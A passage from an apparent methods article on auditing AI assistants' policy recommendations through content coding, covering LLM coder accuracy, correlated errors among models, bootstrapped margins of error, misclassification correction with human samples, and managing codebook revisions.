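|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 41% | 62% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31% | 53% |

The best of these figures is about the same as the human coders' 47 percent on the British extract, but the two don't measure quite the same thing. Li and Fang sampled so that rare categories appeared far more often than in real manifestos, which made the task harder. The models also saw each unit without the sentences around it, and ran with little or no reasoning. A stronger model with the full handbook and the surrounding text could well do better. But the models were scored against a single human coding, which limits how well any model can do, because it can't be expected to predict a coder's arbitrary choices.

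Simplifying the scheme by collapsing its 56 categories into seven domains, as in the right-hand column, would lose most of the detail, and the models would still put more than a third of units in the wrong domain. Many of the confusions are between categories in different domains, so a simpler scheme would have to merge the categories that coders mix up, not just those listed next to each other. An auditor can do this by coding detailed remedies in a pilot and then merging those that nobody can tell apart.

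**Following the codebook.** A person who reads "this category excludes education" will usually follow the rule, but Halterman and Keith found that a small model coded a call for more education funding as welfare expansion even though the codebook explicitly excluded it. They devised several tests for this kind of failure and applied them to a codebook on political violence in Pakistan. In one, they added an arbitrary rule, such as that a category does not apply if the document mentions elephants, and inserted a mention of elephants into some documents. A model that follows instructions should reject the category only when both the rule and the elephants are present. The two models they tested did poorly. In another test, they swapped the names of the categories but left the definitions in place. Accuracy fell, which suggests that the models were relying on the names' ordinary meanings.

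The models tested had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards, so the results don't show that a leading model would fail. The tests are still worth running, because they cost almost nothing and most of the codes in an audit have everyday names. If "rent caps" in the codebook excludes limits on deposits, the auditor should check that the model applies that exclusion.

**Sensitivity to the prompt.** Li and Fang reversed the order of the categories within each domain and gave the list to GPT-5.4-nano again. Its accuracy changed by 0.3 percentage points, but 24 percent of its codes changed. Some of these changes may have been ordinary variation between runs, since this model has no temperature setting. In six comparisons with other models, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed between 24 and 36 percent of the codes, while accuracy changed by less than 1 percentage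 point.

The coding may be stable enough for broad totals, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether individual codes change between runs. A statement like "B recommended rent caps in three of its four answers about rents" depends on a handful of codes, any of which might change on the next run. Running the coder several times, with the categories in a different order each time, would show which units' codes change, and people could then check those units.

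Some model coders also err consistently toward neutrality. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three open models on tweets about abortion, 67.5 percent of which human coders had marked as against it. With a neutral prompt, one model marked 27.9 percent as against and the other two 43.9 percent, because they labeled many of the anti-abortion tweets as having no stance. The pattern held under all four prompts, although the study limits its conclusion to this dataset. A stance coder with the same bias would make both A and B look more neutral than they are, and could hide a real difference between them.

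### Why three models are not three opinions

Using several models and trusting the codes on which they agree helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) used three Claude models to code written instructions for AI programming tools. Kappa between the models was 0.67 to 0.80, but between the models and human coders it was only 0.46 to 0.52. Someone who saw only the agreement between models would think the coding was reliable.

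All three of those models came from Anthropic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer are especially likely to choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions. Accurate models also share more of their errors than weak ones do, so choosing more accurate coders doesn't make them more independent. Using models from different developers reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another type of automated judge, including one from a second vendor. The study lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading and unwritten conventions that the human raters followed, but could not separate them.

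*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measures how much information is lost when judges share errors. The errors of its ten model judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), the ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28 percent of comparisons, treating the judges as independent made one system look significantly better than another when an analysis that allowed for shared errors found no significant difference.

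All eight of Li and Fang's models made the same error of coding some units that opposed economic growth as environmental protection, which is a separate category in the project. For three of the four developers, the better model made this error more often. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 Max moved 60 to 64 percent of the anti-growth units to environmental protection, compared with 38 to 51 percent for the cheaper models. A vote among those three would usually choose environmental protection, so an auditor relying on it would usually record a model's argument for shrinking the economy only as support for protecting the environment.

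Agreement between models can also be less informative because of how researchers chose the models. Stöckl (2026), in *populism-llm*, is using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to build a dataset of scores for 3,327 manifestos. In a pilot on 50 manifestos, Stöckl used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold standard, rejected one version of Gemini because it found too much populism, and chose another whose scores were closer to Claude's. The rejected version may have been worse, but if researchers select coders for their resemblance to Claude, later agreement with Claude is partly a result of the selection, and Claude's mistakes are more likely to survive. A human coding of the same 50 manifestos would have been a better standard.

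A coder model may share biases with the audited model if both come from the same developer. If both learned to treat a certain way of discussing rent control as neutral, the coder may miss a slant that an outsider would notice. Huang and colleagues raised a similar concern about using Claude to label the values in Claude's answers. For the coding of policy text, this concern is plausible but largely unmeasured, since the evidence that a developer's models share errors comes from multiple-choice questions, not from models reading their own prose.

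An auditor can directly measure a coder's favouritism toward models from its own developer. Suppose a coder from model A's developer finds that A takes a side in 20 percent of units and model B in 30 percent, while a coder from B's developer finds the reverse. The models can't each be more one-sided than the other, so at least one coder is favouring the model from its own developer. If both coders put B 10 points above A, favouritism is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

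### A procedure for the audit of A and B

The auditor starts by replacing the models' names with random codes, removing phrases such as "as an assistant made by…", and mixing the two sets of answers. Coders see the whole answer, because they need the context, but never a batch from one model alone. These steps won't hide a distinctive style, so at the end the auditor can ask the human coders to guess which answers came from the same model. If they guess well, the auditor should report it.

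Two people then code 30 randomly chosen answers from each model, about 720 units in all, without seeing each other's codes or any codes assigned by a model. At a minute per unit, this takes each person 12 hours. Before the coders discuss their codes, the auditor calculates agreement separately for topic, stance, speaker and form, because a high figure for topic would otherwise hide a poor one for stance. The auditor should also calculate agreement separately for A and B. If the coders agree well on A's bullets and badly on B's qualified paragraphs, a single average would hide that B's results are less certain.

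If coders agree poorly on a category, the auditor checks which other categories they confuse it with, rewrites the rule or merges the categories, and tests again. The new test uses new answers, because retesting on the old ones would mostly measure how well the coders remember their discussion.

Three language models from different developers, preferably not the developers of A or B, code all 4,800 units. The auditor compares each model's codes with the human sample and counts how often all three models agree on a code that differs from the human one. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes before relying on a vote. A random sample of 720 units may contain too few cases of a rare remedy to be useful, so the auditor should add extra units that at least one model assigned to that remedy, and leave them out when estimating overall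 agreement.

The sample used to test agreement has to include the hard cases. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) had two people code 204 tweets by topic, then tested its model only on the 173 on which they agreed, which it describes as standard practice. This is a sensible way to check whether a model makes plain mistakes, but the model went on to code ambiguous tweets as well, and the test couldn't show how it handled them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* compared two model judges' scores with its author's hand scores for 700 answers on a ten-point scale, and the judges came within about a point on the answers they scored. Before the comparison, the author dropped 33 answers, including 15 that the author had scored at least two points apart on two readings. Those 15 are a useful measure of how unstable the author's scores were.

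Some disagreements come from slips, which discussion can correct. Others come from a gap in the codebook and need a new rule. The rest come from ambiguous text. "The city could look at how landlords set rents" might be a cautious proposal for rent caps or a suggestion to collect more data, and training the coders further will not settle which. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues handle this kind of doubt by having their automatic classifier label a speech "mix" if its confidence in a topic is below 0.60, which happened for 9 to 11 percent of their test speeches. An auditor can go further and store both codes with the reason for the dispute. The sentence about landlords would then count as half a unit for rent caps and half for data collection, and anyone who disagreed could recalculate the totals without it.

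## Carrying coding error into the results

Suppose proposals for more public spending make up 30 percent of model A's units and 26 percent of model B's. Two kinds of error could have produced the gap. The models would have written somewhat different answers if the auditor had sent the same requests an hour later, and another coder would have coded some units differently. Collecting more answers reduces the first kind of error, but it doesn't correct mistakes that a coder makes consistently.

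### Resampling a manifesto

For decades the Manifesto Project's data came without margins of error, which Benoit, Laver and Mikhaylov (2009) set out to supply in *Treating words as data with error*. They treated a manifesto as one of many texts a party could have written from the same policy position. A drafting committee might have added a paragraph on pensions or cut a sentence on crime without anyone in the party changing their mind about either.

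Nobody can collect those other texts, so Benoit and colleagues simulated them by bootstrapping. For a manifesto of 1,000 coded units, a computer draws 1,000 units at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some units turn up several times and others not at all. The computer calculates the party's scores from this new set and repeats the process many times. The range that contains the middle 95 percent of the scores is the 95 percent interval.

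*Issues and Challenges in Estimating Political Preferences from Text* (Benoit 2009) gives the example of the British Conservatives' 1997 manifesto, which scores 25.7 on RILE, the left-right index. The interval runs from 20.7 to 31.4, which implies a standard error of about 2.7 points. If the party's next manifesto had the same standard error, its score would have to differ by about 7.6 points for the change to be statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level.

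Estimates from short manifestos are much less certain than those from long ones. The project's texts range from 5 to 5,000 units. For a category with a true share of 20 percent, the standard error is about 18 percentage points in the shortest text and 0.6 in the longest.

Benoit and colleagues calculated errors for every category and scale in more than 3,000 manifestos and used them to correct results in prominent published work. *CMP Random Error Estimates*, the web page that distributes the figures, lists two 2006 studies that they re-analysed, one on whether niche parties shift their policies differently from mainstream ones and the other on the dimensions of politics in the European Parliament. In *Measurement issues in the comparative manifesto project data set*, Mikhaylov (2009) reviewed research on whether parties' positions affect government spending and found that uncertainty in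 the data, together with the way researchers had built their scales, could explain most of the positive findings.

Researchers had already suspected that much of the apparent movement between elections was noise. McDonald, Mendes and Kim compared the project's left-right scores with expert surveys, in which parties hardly move, and found systematic movement for one-third of the parties. This is a reason to distrust an account of any single shift, though it doesn't prove that the other parties stood still.

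Bootstrapping has two limits that matter for an audit. It treats every unit as a separate draw, but parties write in chapters, so a sentence about hospitals usually follows another about hospitals. This could make the intervals too narrow. They could also be too wide if a party's drafting committee decides in advance to give health a tenth of the space. Bootstrapping also redraws units with the codes they already have. The coder's random errors add to the spread and widen the interval, but a consistent misreading appears in every redrawn text and shifts the whole interval.

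### Asking the model again

An auditor can observe the variation between repeated runs, which Benoit and colleagues had to simulate. Suppose A receives the same 200 requests on five occasions, and public spending takes up 29.1, 31.0, 30.2, 28.6 and 31.6 percent of the units. The standard deviation of 1.3 points estimates how far A's result would move if the auditor repeated the same requests. Averaging the five runs would reduce the error to about 0.6 points.

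Some of that spread may come from the coder. To find out how much, the auditor can have one set of 200 answers coded five times. If those results have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, variation in A's answers has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, because the two variances add up to the total (0.5² + 1.2² = 1.3²). Setting the temperature to zero would make A's five runs nearly identical, but only by removing variation that ordinary users experience.

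Repeated runs don't measure how much the results depend on the choice of requests. Another auditor might have picked 50 different problems, some of which would lead to more spending proposals. An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about policy problems in general has to include this variation in the margin of error too.

### Why 2,400 units are worth about 750

The textbook standard error for a share p among n units is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), which is 0.9 percentage points for a share of 30 percent among A's 2,400 units. This formula assumes that the units are independent, like the answers of 2,400 strangers in an opinion poll. But once a model has begun to explain a subsidy, its next sentence is probably about the same subsidy.

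The **within-answer correlation** measures this resemblance. It is 0 when two units from the same answer are no more alike than two from different answers, and 1 when all units in an answer have the same code. With n units in total, m units per answer and a correlation of ρ, the effective number of units is n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ). If the correlation is 0.2 and each answer has 12 units, the divisor is 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2, so 2,400 units give as much information as 750 independent ones. The standard error for the 30 percent share rises from 0.9 to 1.7 points.

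This changes whether the gap between A and B is statistically significant. Under the textbook formula, the 4-point gap has a standard error of 1.3 and looks highly significant. With 750 effective units per model, the standard error is 2.3, and the gap is not significant at the usual threshold.

Longer answers would barely help. If each of the 200 answers had 24 units instead of 12, the auditor would have 4,800 units to code but an effective number of only 857. Doubling the number of answers instead would require the same amount of coding and raise the effective number to 1,500.

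The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption here. In a real audit, auditors can estimate it from the coded answers. It will differ by category, since a single remedy may fill half an answer while caveats are scattered across all the answers.

Answers to the four wordings of one problem will also resemble each other. The simplest way to allow for everything at once is to bootstrap whole problems instead of units. The computer draws 50 problems with replacement, keeps all four answers from both models for each, and recalculates the gap, perhaps 2,000 times. A draw with many problems that invite spending proposals will raise both models' shares and leave the gap about the same, so the interval for the gap may be narrower than the 2.3-point standard error suggests. An auditor who only wants to describe these 50 problems should use repeated runs instead.

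### How coding errors pull shares together

Coding error can distort a share even when the number of units is enormous. A **misclassification matrix** gives, for each true category, the probability that a coder assigns each possible code. Here is one for a coder who looks for a single remedy:

| | Coded as the remedy | Coded as something else |
|---|---|---|
| Truly the remedy | 70% | 30% |
| Truly something else | 10% | 90% |

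If the remedy's true share is 10 percent, the coder finds 70 percent of those units, which adds 7 points to the observed share. The coder also wrongly flags 10 percent of the remaining units, which adds 9 points, so the observed share is 16 percent. If the true share is 50 percent, the observed share is 35 + 5, or 40 percent. A true gap of 40 points between two models therefore shrinks to 24, because the small share is overestimated and the large one is underestimated. With these error rates, the observed share is correct only when the true share is 25 percent.

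To undo the damage, the auditor subtracts the false-flag rate from the observed share and divides by the difference between the two rates:

true share = (observed share − 0.10) ÷ 0.60

This formula turns 16 percent back into 10, and 40 back into 50. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Mikhaylov and colleagues cite a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on that problem.

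With many categories, the calculation needs matrix algebra. Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, write the observed shares as the matrix multiplied by the true shares, so multiplying the observed shares by the inverse of the matrix gives the true shares.

They also show why averaging several coders doesn't correct the error. In their example, there are two categories, and 70 percent of documents belong to the first. A coder who is right 80 percent of the time reports 62 percent, and one who is right 90 percent of the time reports 66 percent. The average, 64 percent, is still too low because both coders underestimate the share.

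Researchers rarely know the matrix, so Grimmer and colleagues ask what they could infer from agreement between the coders. These two agree on 70 percent of documents. Their average accuracy can't be above 85 percent, because at most one of them is right whenever they disagree. But there is no minimum, since they might make the same mistakes. If we assume only that each coder is right at least 65 percent of the time in each category, the true share could be anywhere from 45 to 98 percent. Assuming that both are equally accurate in the two categories, and as accurate overall as their agreement allows, narrows the range to 70 to 76 percent, which excludes the 64 percent most researchers would have reported. But the narrower range depends on an optimistic assumption that an auditor couldn't check without a trusted set of codes.

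### When the correction fails

The formula works only if the error rates fit the text being coded. Suppose the remedy's true share is 30 percent for both A and B. The coder catches 70 percent of cases in A's plain bullets but only 50 percent in B's qualified paragraphs. It wrongly flags 10 percent of other units in both. The observed shares are 28 percent for A and 22 percent for B. An auditor who applies A's rates to both models would correct these to 30 and 20 percent. The true gap is zero, but the correction has widened the measured gap from 6 points to 10.

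Separate error rates for each model would solve this, but estimating them would take a lot of coded text. A matrix of error rates for all 56 manifesto categories has 3,136 entries, and the two extracts in the experiment by Mikhaylov and colleagues had 179 units between them, so many categories can have appeared only a few times, if at all. Error rates from a 1983 British manifesto also may not apply to a Greek one, let alone to a chatbot.

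The correction also magnifies noise. Dividing by 0.60 multiplies the standard error of the observed share by 1.7, and uncertainty in the error rates adds to that. If the coder caught only 30 percent of cases, the divisor would be 0.20 and the standard error would grow fivefold. For rare remedies, the correction can produce an impossible result. An observed share of 8 percent gives a corrected share of −3 percent, either because chance lowered the observed share or because the false-flag rate is lower in these answers than in the text used to estimate it.

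### Conclusions that change with the coder

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors lead researchers to the wrong conclusion when language models do the coding. They took 37 coding tasks from 21 social science datasets, including four on party manifestos, and had 18 models code the texts with five to seven prompts per task. This produced 13 million codes, which they used to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they checked whether the models' codes led to the same conclusion as the human codes.

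The best models gave the wrong answer about 31 percent of the time, and the smallest about 50 percent. These figures give equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. GPT-4o found a significant difference in 26 percent of cases where the human codes showed none. When the human codes did show one, it missed the difference in 32 percent of cases and reversed its direction in 4 percent. Even when a model correctly found a difference, its estimate of the size was off by at least 41 percent on average.

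Accuracy on individual texts was a poor predictor of whether the conclusions were correct. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt had F1 scores of 93 percent and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The misclassification matrix suggests how this can happen. A few errors concentrated in one group of texts can create or hide a difference between groups, while many more errors spread evenly would only shrink it.

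A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference. For 98 percent of the real differences, at least one combination hid the difference, and for 68 percent, at least one reversed it. When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, false differences were still possible for 70 percent of hypotheses. Someone who tries several prompts in good faith and keeps the one whose results look most sensible runs a milder version of the same risk.

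The 31 percent may be too high for an audit today. The models tested are old, and the strongest was GPT-4o. Baumann and colleagues also count a conclusion as wrong if the human codes give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's codes give 0.06, although the evidence is almost the same. They acknowledge that the results from human codes are themselves estimates, and errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold. But they also removed texts on which human coders disagreed, which made the task easier than real coding. Increases in model size also helped less and less. In one family, moving from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters reduced the error rate only from 37 to 32 percent. Newer models probably do better, but an auditor would have to measure the improvement on the answers being audited.

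The style of the prompt, meaning whether it was detailed and whether it included examples, accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation that the study's statistical model explained. This doesn't show that wording is harmless, because the model explained only 15 percent of the total variation and didn't include differences between paraphrases of the same prompt.

### Correcting machine codes with a human sample

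An auditor can correct for a machine's errors without knowing why it makes them. The method needs a random sample of units that people have also coded:

1. The machine codes all 2,400 units from each model.
2. The auditor draws a random sample, and people code it without seeing the machine's codes.
3. Within the sample, the auditor subtracts the machine's share for a remedy from the human share.
4. The auditor adds that difference to the machine's share for all 2,400 units.

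The 30 answers per model that two people have already coded can serve as the sample, provided the auditor drew them at random. Take the case above, in which the remedy's true share is 30 percent for both models but the machine misses more of it in B's paragraphs:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's share, all 2,400 units | 28.0% | 22.0% |
| Human share, sample of 360 | 31.1% | 28.9% |
| Machine's share, same 360 | 28.9% | 21.1% |
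| Difference | +2.2 | +7.8 |
| Corrected share | 30.2% | 29.8% |

The false gap of 6 points has almost disappeared. The auditor did not have to assume that the machine codes A's and B's answers equally well, because each model's correction came from its own answers.

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. **Design-based supervised learning**, which Egami and colleagues developed for text coding, reaches the same result for a share by adjusting individual units. Each unit in the sample had a 15 percent chance of selection, so each error found there stands for 1 ÷ 0.15, or 6.7, errors in the full set. A unit the machine missed gets a value of 6.7 instead of 0. A unit it wrongly flagged gets 1 − 6.7, or −5.7. All other units keep the machine's code. The adjusted values are not meaningful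 individually, but their average is the corrected share. The auditor can also use them in a regression, for example to test whether the wording of the request matters.

Baumann and colleagues explain that the method works however the machine is biased, as long as the auditor knows each unit's chance of selection and no unit's chance is zero. A sample of units that somebody found interesting doesn't meet these conditions. Neither does a sample made up only of units on which the machines disagreed, because it contains none of the mistakes they share.

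Units don't need equal chances of being picked for human coding, so the extra units that people code for a rare remedy can count too. If people code every unit that any machine flagged as rent caps and a random tenth of the rest, each error in that tenth counts ten times. Without that tenth, they couldn't find rent caps that all the machines missed.

The correction also treats the human codes as the truth. It moves the result towards what these particular coders would have found in all 2,400 units, including anything they both misread. If the auditor used the sample to choose the machine or improve its prompt, the machine's errors will look smaller in that sample than in the other units, so the correction needs a fresh sample.

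### How much the machine adds

Removing the bias doesn't make an estimate precise. For a true share of 30 percent, and leaving clustering aside for the moment, the standard errors would be roughly as follows:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 360 human codes alone | 2.4 points |
| With a machine that catches 70% and wrongly flags 10% | 2.2 points |
| With a machine that catches 95% and wrongly flags 2% | 1.2 points |

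The weaker machine codes 2,400 units but adds almost no information to the 360 human codes. The better one halves the error. Unless the machine is very accurate, a corrected result therefore warrants about as much confidence as a result from the human sample alone.

Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested 21 ways of combining human and machine codes. Design-based supervised learning and a related method reduced false findings to the expected rate but increased the share of real differences that researchers would miss, by as much as 60 percentage points. Using 100 human codes alone gave false findings about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 percent for uncorrected mixtures of human and machine codes. This lower rate is not strong evidence for human coding alone, because a method can also achieve it by finding very little. Labels assigned at random gave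 false findings only 8 percent of the time but missed 93 percent of the real differences. Even with 1,000 human codes, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20 percent.

Clustering makes the human sample even less precise. The 360 units come from only 30 answers, so if the within-answer correlation is 0.2, the standard error for human codes alone is about 4.3 points rather than 2.4. To reduce this error, the auditor could have people code two units from each of 180 answers. They would code the same number of units but read six times as many answers for context. The extra reading is probably worth it when a comparison depends on a difference of a few points.

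The auditor can combine all of this uncertainty into one interval for the gap between A and B by resampling whole problems again. Each time the computer draws 50 problems, it includes any human codes for them and recalculates both the machine's shares and the corrections. The spread of the resulting gaps then reflects chance in the writing, the choice of problems and the machine's errors. With only 30 human-coded answers per model, some draws will contain very few of them, which is another reason to spread the sample over more answers.

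The auditor should still run the analysis with each of the three coding models and a few versions of the prompt. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing these combinations before the analysis and reporting all the results. The uncorrected gaps may differ a lot, but the corrected gaps should be closer together because each is an estimate of what the same people would have found. If B is still 6 points below A after correction with one coding model and 3 points above A with another, the human sample is too small to settle whether A or B proposes more public spending.

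## Changing the categories without losing comparability

Any list of policy categories goes out of date. The Manifesto Project wrote most of its list before communism collapsed in Europe, and the 56 categories include none for privatisation or AI. If researchers keep the list unchanged, coders file new issues under old headings, and the data don't show those issues separately. But if researchers change the list, they may no longer know whether a figure moved because of the manifestos or the new coding rules.

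The Manifesto Project kept its categories and added subcategories under them. The U.S. Policy Agendas Project changed its categories and recoded decades of old records to match. Both approaches have drawbacks, but an auditor who stores every answer can avoid much of both.

### Subcategories that fold back

The Manifesto Project first needed new categories when it began to code parties in post-communist countries. Volkens required every new subcategory to nest inside one of the 56 standard categories. "Privatisation: Positive" has the code 4011 because it belongs to 401, "Free Enterprise". A researcher who wants to compare Hungary with Spain can merge the subcategories into their parent categories to recover the original 56.

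The project created more than 80 subcategories for transitional democracies, then folded 30 back because they were almost empty. Coders had to use the remaining 53 for every party in these countries. Volkens observed that even trained coders tend to create too many subcategories, some containing only one or two units. Coders had to ask the supervisor before adding any, because otherwise "you may destroy the comparability of the data".

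Nesting keeps the totals comparable only if every subcategory belongs under its parent. "Communist: Positive" and "Communist: Negative" both sit under "Political Authority", which RILE counts as right-wing. If a researcher merges the subcategories into the parent before calculating RILE, a party's score moves to the right whether it praises the communists or condemns them. An auditor who records stance separately from topic won't have this problem.

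The fifth version of the scheme used subcategories for other countries too. Immigration was one reason to want them. According to LSE's *Why automated coding of party positions from manifestos may produce misleading conclusions* (2017), the codes before the 2014 codebook bundled immigration with other topics and didn't really measure it. A coder had to put a call for less immigration under a broader category, such as national way of life or multiculturalism.

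Rereading the uncoded units for a common theme, as Volkens requires, is a good way to find an issue that has no category. But it would have missed immigration, because the units about immigration already had codes. An auditor should therefore also occasionally read a sample from the largest categories to check whether many units in any of them are about a new issue.

Adding a subcategory doesn't change the codes in texts that coders have already finished. *Working with the manifestoR package* (Lewandowski 2016), a guide to the project's software, shows how the online collection labels each document with the version of the handbook its coder used. The Austrian Greens' 2002 manifesto is labelled version 3, and its opening lines have the code 305, "Political Authority". In the German Social Democrats' 2017 manifesto, a sentence about their candidate for chancellor has the newer code 305.1. A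 researcher can merge 305.1 into 305 to compare the two parties on political authority, but can't tell from the Greens' total how much would have been coded 305.1.

To find out, someone would have to reread the old text and often code it from scratch. In Lewandowski's guide, a search for Belgian manifestos in the 2024 collection returned 194 entries, of which 166 had machine-readable text and only 48 had digital codes attached to the units. Researchers who need the missing codes may have to do the coding themselves. For the LSE article, which compared several ways of measuring parties' positions on immigration, researchers hand-coded 283 manifestos from 1993 to 2013.

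A second layer of codes can add detail without changing the first. *Content analysing multi-level authority and cultural identity claims* (Volkens, Alonso and Gómez, 2009) examines which level of government Spain's parties thought should hold power, a question the national scheme barely covers. The study used 58 programmes for elections to Spain's 17 regional assemblies. Coders gave each unit its usual policy code and another for claims about authority or cultural identity. The yes-or-no tag for AI suggested earlier works the same way. Coders make one more decision per unit, and the existing series stays as it was.

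### Recoding the past

The U.S. Policy Agendas Project revised its codebook in 2014, mainly to bring it closer to the one shared by projects in other countries. Immigration, previously a subtopic of labor (code 530), became a major topic. The project also added a subtopic for fisheries and merged eight codes for particular countries and regions into one.

Most of these changes were easy to apply to datasets with detailed codes, for example by replacing every 530 with 900. The project's sample of *New York Times* stories had only major topics, so the project had to search everything under labor for stories that mentioned immigration. Auditors should store codes at the finest level they can reliably assign, since two codes can be merged in seconds but may take weeks to separate.

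In 2019 the Comparative Agendas Project gave every subtopic a written rule for what belongs in it. It also moved abortion from the subtopic for privacy (208) to the one for gender and sexual orientation (202), and unemployment insurance from social welfare to labor. It dropped a rarely used health code, 336, after recoding its contents. *US Codebook Revisions and Dataset Updates* (2019) lists 15 datasets that received the new codes, including hearings, laws, Supreme Court cases and both parties' platforms. The dataset of congressional bills alone has more than 460,000 entries.

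Recoding gives users one consistent series, but it changes numbers that people have already published. Abortion moved within civil rights, so the total for that major topic stayed the same. Unemployment insurance moved from social welfare to labor, which lowered the recorded past attention to social welfare and raised it for labor. Someone who tried to reproduce a 2017 article on welfare with the new files could get a different answer without either analysis being wrong. The project therefore supplies archived versions of the codebook and data on request, and doesn't apply later corrections to them. The Manifesto Project also keeps old releases. The 2019 version described by Volkens and colleagues is still online with its own codebook and release notes, and a notice that a newer version exists.

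The 2019 codebook is inconsistent about abortion in a way that an auditor could easily repeat. Its list of changes puts anything that mentions abortion in 202, but the definition of 202 doesn't mention abortion, and the definition of 208 still covers reproductive rights and gives abortion rights as an example. A new coder who relied on the definitions would put new abortion hearings in 208 while the old ones stayed in 202, and attention to gender issues would seem to fall in the year that coder started. A coder trained on previously coded hearings would probably catch the mistake, but a language model given only the definitions would have no earlier coding to check against.

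Some changes in vocabulary need no new category. After 2001 the US government renamed many of its activities, partly because it had created the Department of Homeland Security. If the project had added a major topic with that name, measured attention to homeland security would have risen from zero in 2002 while attention to air travel fell, even if Congress had gone on discussing airport checks as before. The project avoids this false break by coding these items by substance, as it does with terrorism. Only the department's budget and other broad matters go under an existing code for civil defense, which now includes homeland security in its title.

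An auditor can apply this rule when a model changes its wording. If A recommended "rent caps" in March and "rent stabilisation" in September, the auditor should code each recommendation by what the policy does to rents.

### One list for fifteen projects

The national agendas projects had a similar problem across countries. Each had adapted the American codebook to its own politics, and by the time Shaun Bevan set out to reconcile them, 15 projects had between 225 and about 450 subtopics each. *Gone Fishing*, his set of slides about the work, describes a search for a middle ground. No project had to adopt another country's list, and Bevan combined existing codes wherever possible to avoid recoding. The resulting master codebook had 21 major topics and 213 subtopics.

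Immigration shows why Bevan could not just choose the most common arrangement. One project might code it under civil rights, while a project in a country with many seasonal workers might code it under labor. Scholars of the European Union would call it a policy area of its own, and it became one in the master codebook. Culture also became its own area, because it matters in many countries where governments protect a language. The old lists of foreign countries, with codes for the Soviet Union and its former republics, reflected what Bevan calls a "Cold War Mentality". He replaced them with a general code for a specific country or region, to be used only as a last resort.

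Combining codes works when each national code fits entirely inside one master code. If a country used a single code for both immigration and seasonal labor, combining codes could not separate the two, and someone would have to reread the items. An auditor who wants to compare results with another team's faces the same limit.

Every item in the American datasets now has a national code and a master code, so a researcher can study the United States in detail or compare it with Denmark. The two codes can differ. For example, the master list in the Comparative Agendas Project's *CAP Topics* (2022) keeps abortion rights under 208, but the American project no longer puts them there. The same page warns of "coding drift" as projects struggle to fit their own country's policies into the common list.

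Readers who know only the year in a codebook's citation can't be sure which definitions the coders used. The Comparative Agendas Project asks users to cite a codebook from 2025, but the master list beneath that citation is version 1.1, dated August 2022. *Public Law* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025), a dataset page from the American project, gives a codebook from 2023 as the one to cite. A version number on every coded unit would identify the definitions used.

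### A split that looks like a change in the model

Suppose the auditor codes model A's answers in March, using version 1 of the codebook, and finds that 240 of 2,400 units, or 10 percent, propose tighter market rules. By September the developer has released a new version of A. The auditor sends it the same 200 requests and again gets 2,400 units. Because many of the market rules proposed in March were limits on prices, the auditor now splits the category into "price limits" and "other market rules".

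| | March answers, version 1 | September answers, version 2 | 600 March units, recoded with version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits | no such code | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Other market rules | no such code | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| All market rules | 10.0% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

An auditor who continued the old line on the chart with "other market rules" would report a fall from 10 to 6 percent. Adding the two new codes avoids that mistake, but the total then appears to have risen by 1.5 points, as if the new A expressed more support for regulation.

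The last column shows that the split didn't nest inside the old category in practice, although it looked as if it would. Coders counted 60 of those 600 March units as market rules under version 1 and 69 under version 2. The extra nine are proposals such as "Freeze rail fares", which coders used to file under cheaper public transport but moved to "price limits" once they had that heading.

Since the auditor coded the same 600 units twice, only the nine that changed category create uncertainty about the effect of the new codebook. The standard error is about 0.5 points, or somewhat more if several of the nine come from the same answer. The auditor could restore the old boundary by adding a rule that codes fare freezes as public transport again. If fare freezes belong with price limits, it is better to recode all the March answers with version 2 and publish the restated figure next to the original.

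### Keeping track of the changes

The auditor should number each version of the codebook and store that number with every unit. The codebook should change only between rounds of the audit. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, a study of instructions for AI programming tools, looked for missing categories in two rounds on 80 previously unused documents, revised the list, and fixed it before the main coding began. It also placed each of its 14 detailed codes for a statement's function in a coarser scheme, which makes it easier to map later revisions back to the coarser categories.

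A log should record what changed, when and why, with an example of a unit that prompted the change. An entry such as "Split market rules because 45 percent of them were price limits, which A and B treat differently" lets a later reader judge whether the reason still holds, which "Split market rules" alone does not. The definitions have to change on the same day as the log, or the codebook will end up like the one that lists abortion under two categories.

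Old versions of the codebook should be public. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reran published political science studies with a language model as coder and found that most had no public codebook. The researchers had to reconstruct the rules from each article, with GPT-5.5 drafting them and people checking the drafts. Such a reconstruction can recover the main idea of a category, but probably not the exceptions coders agreed on among themselves.

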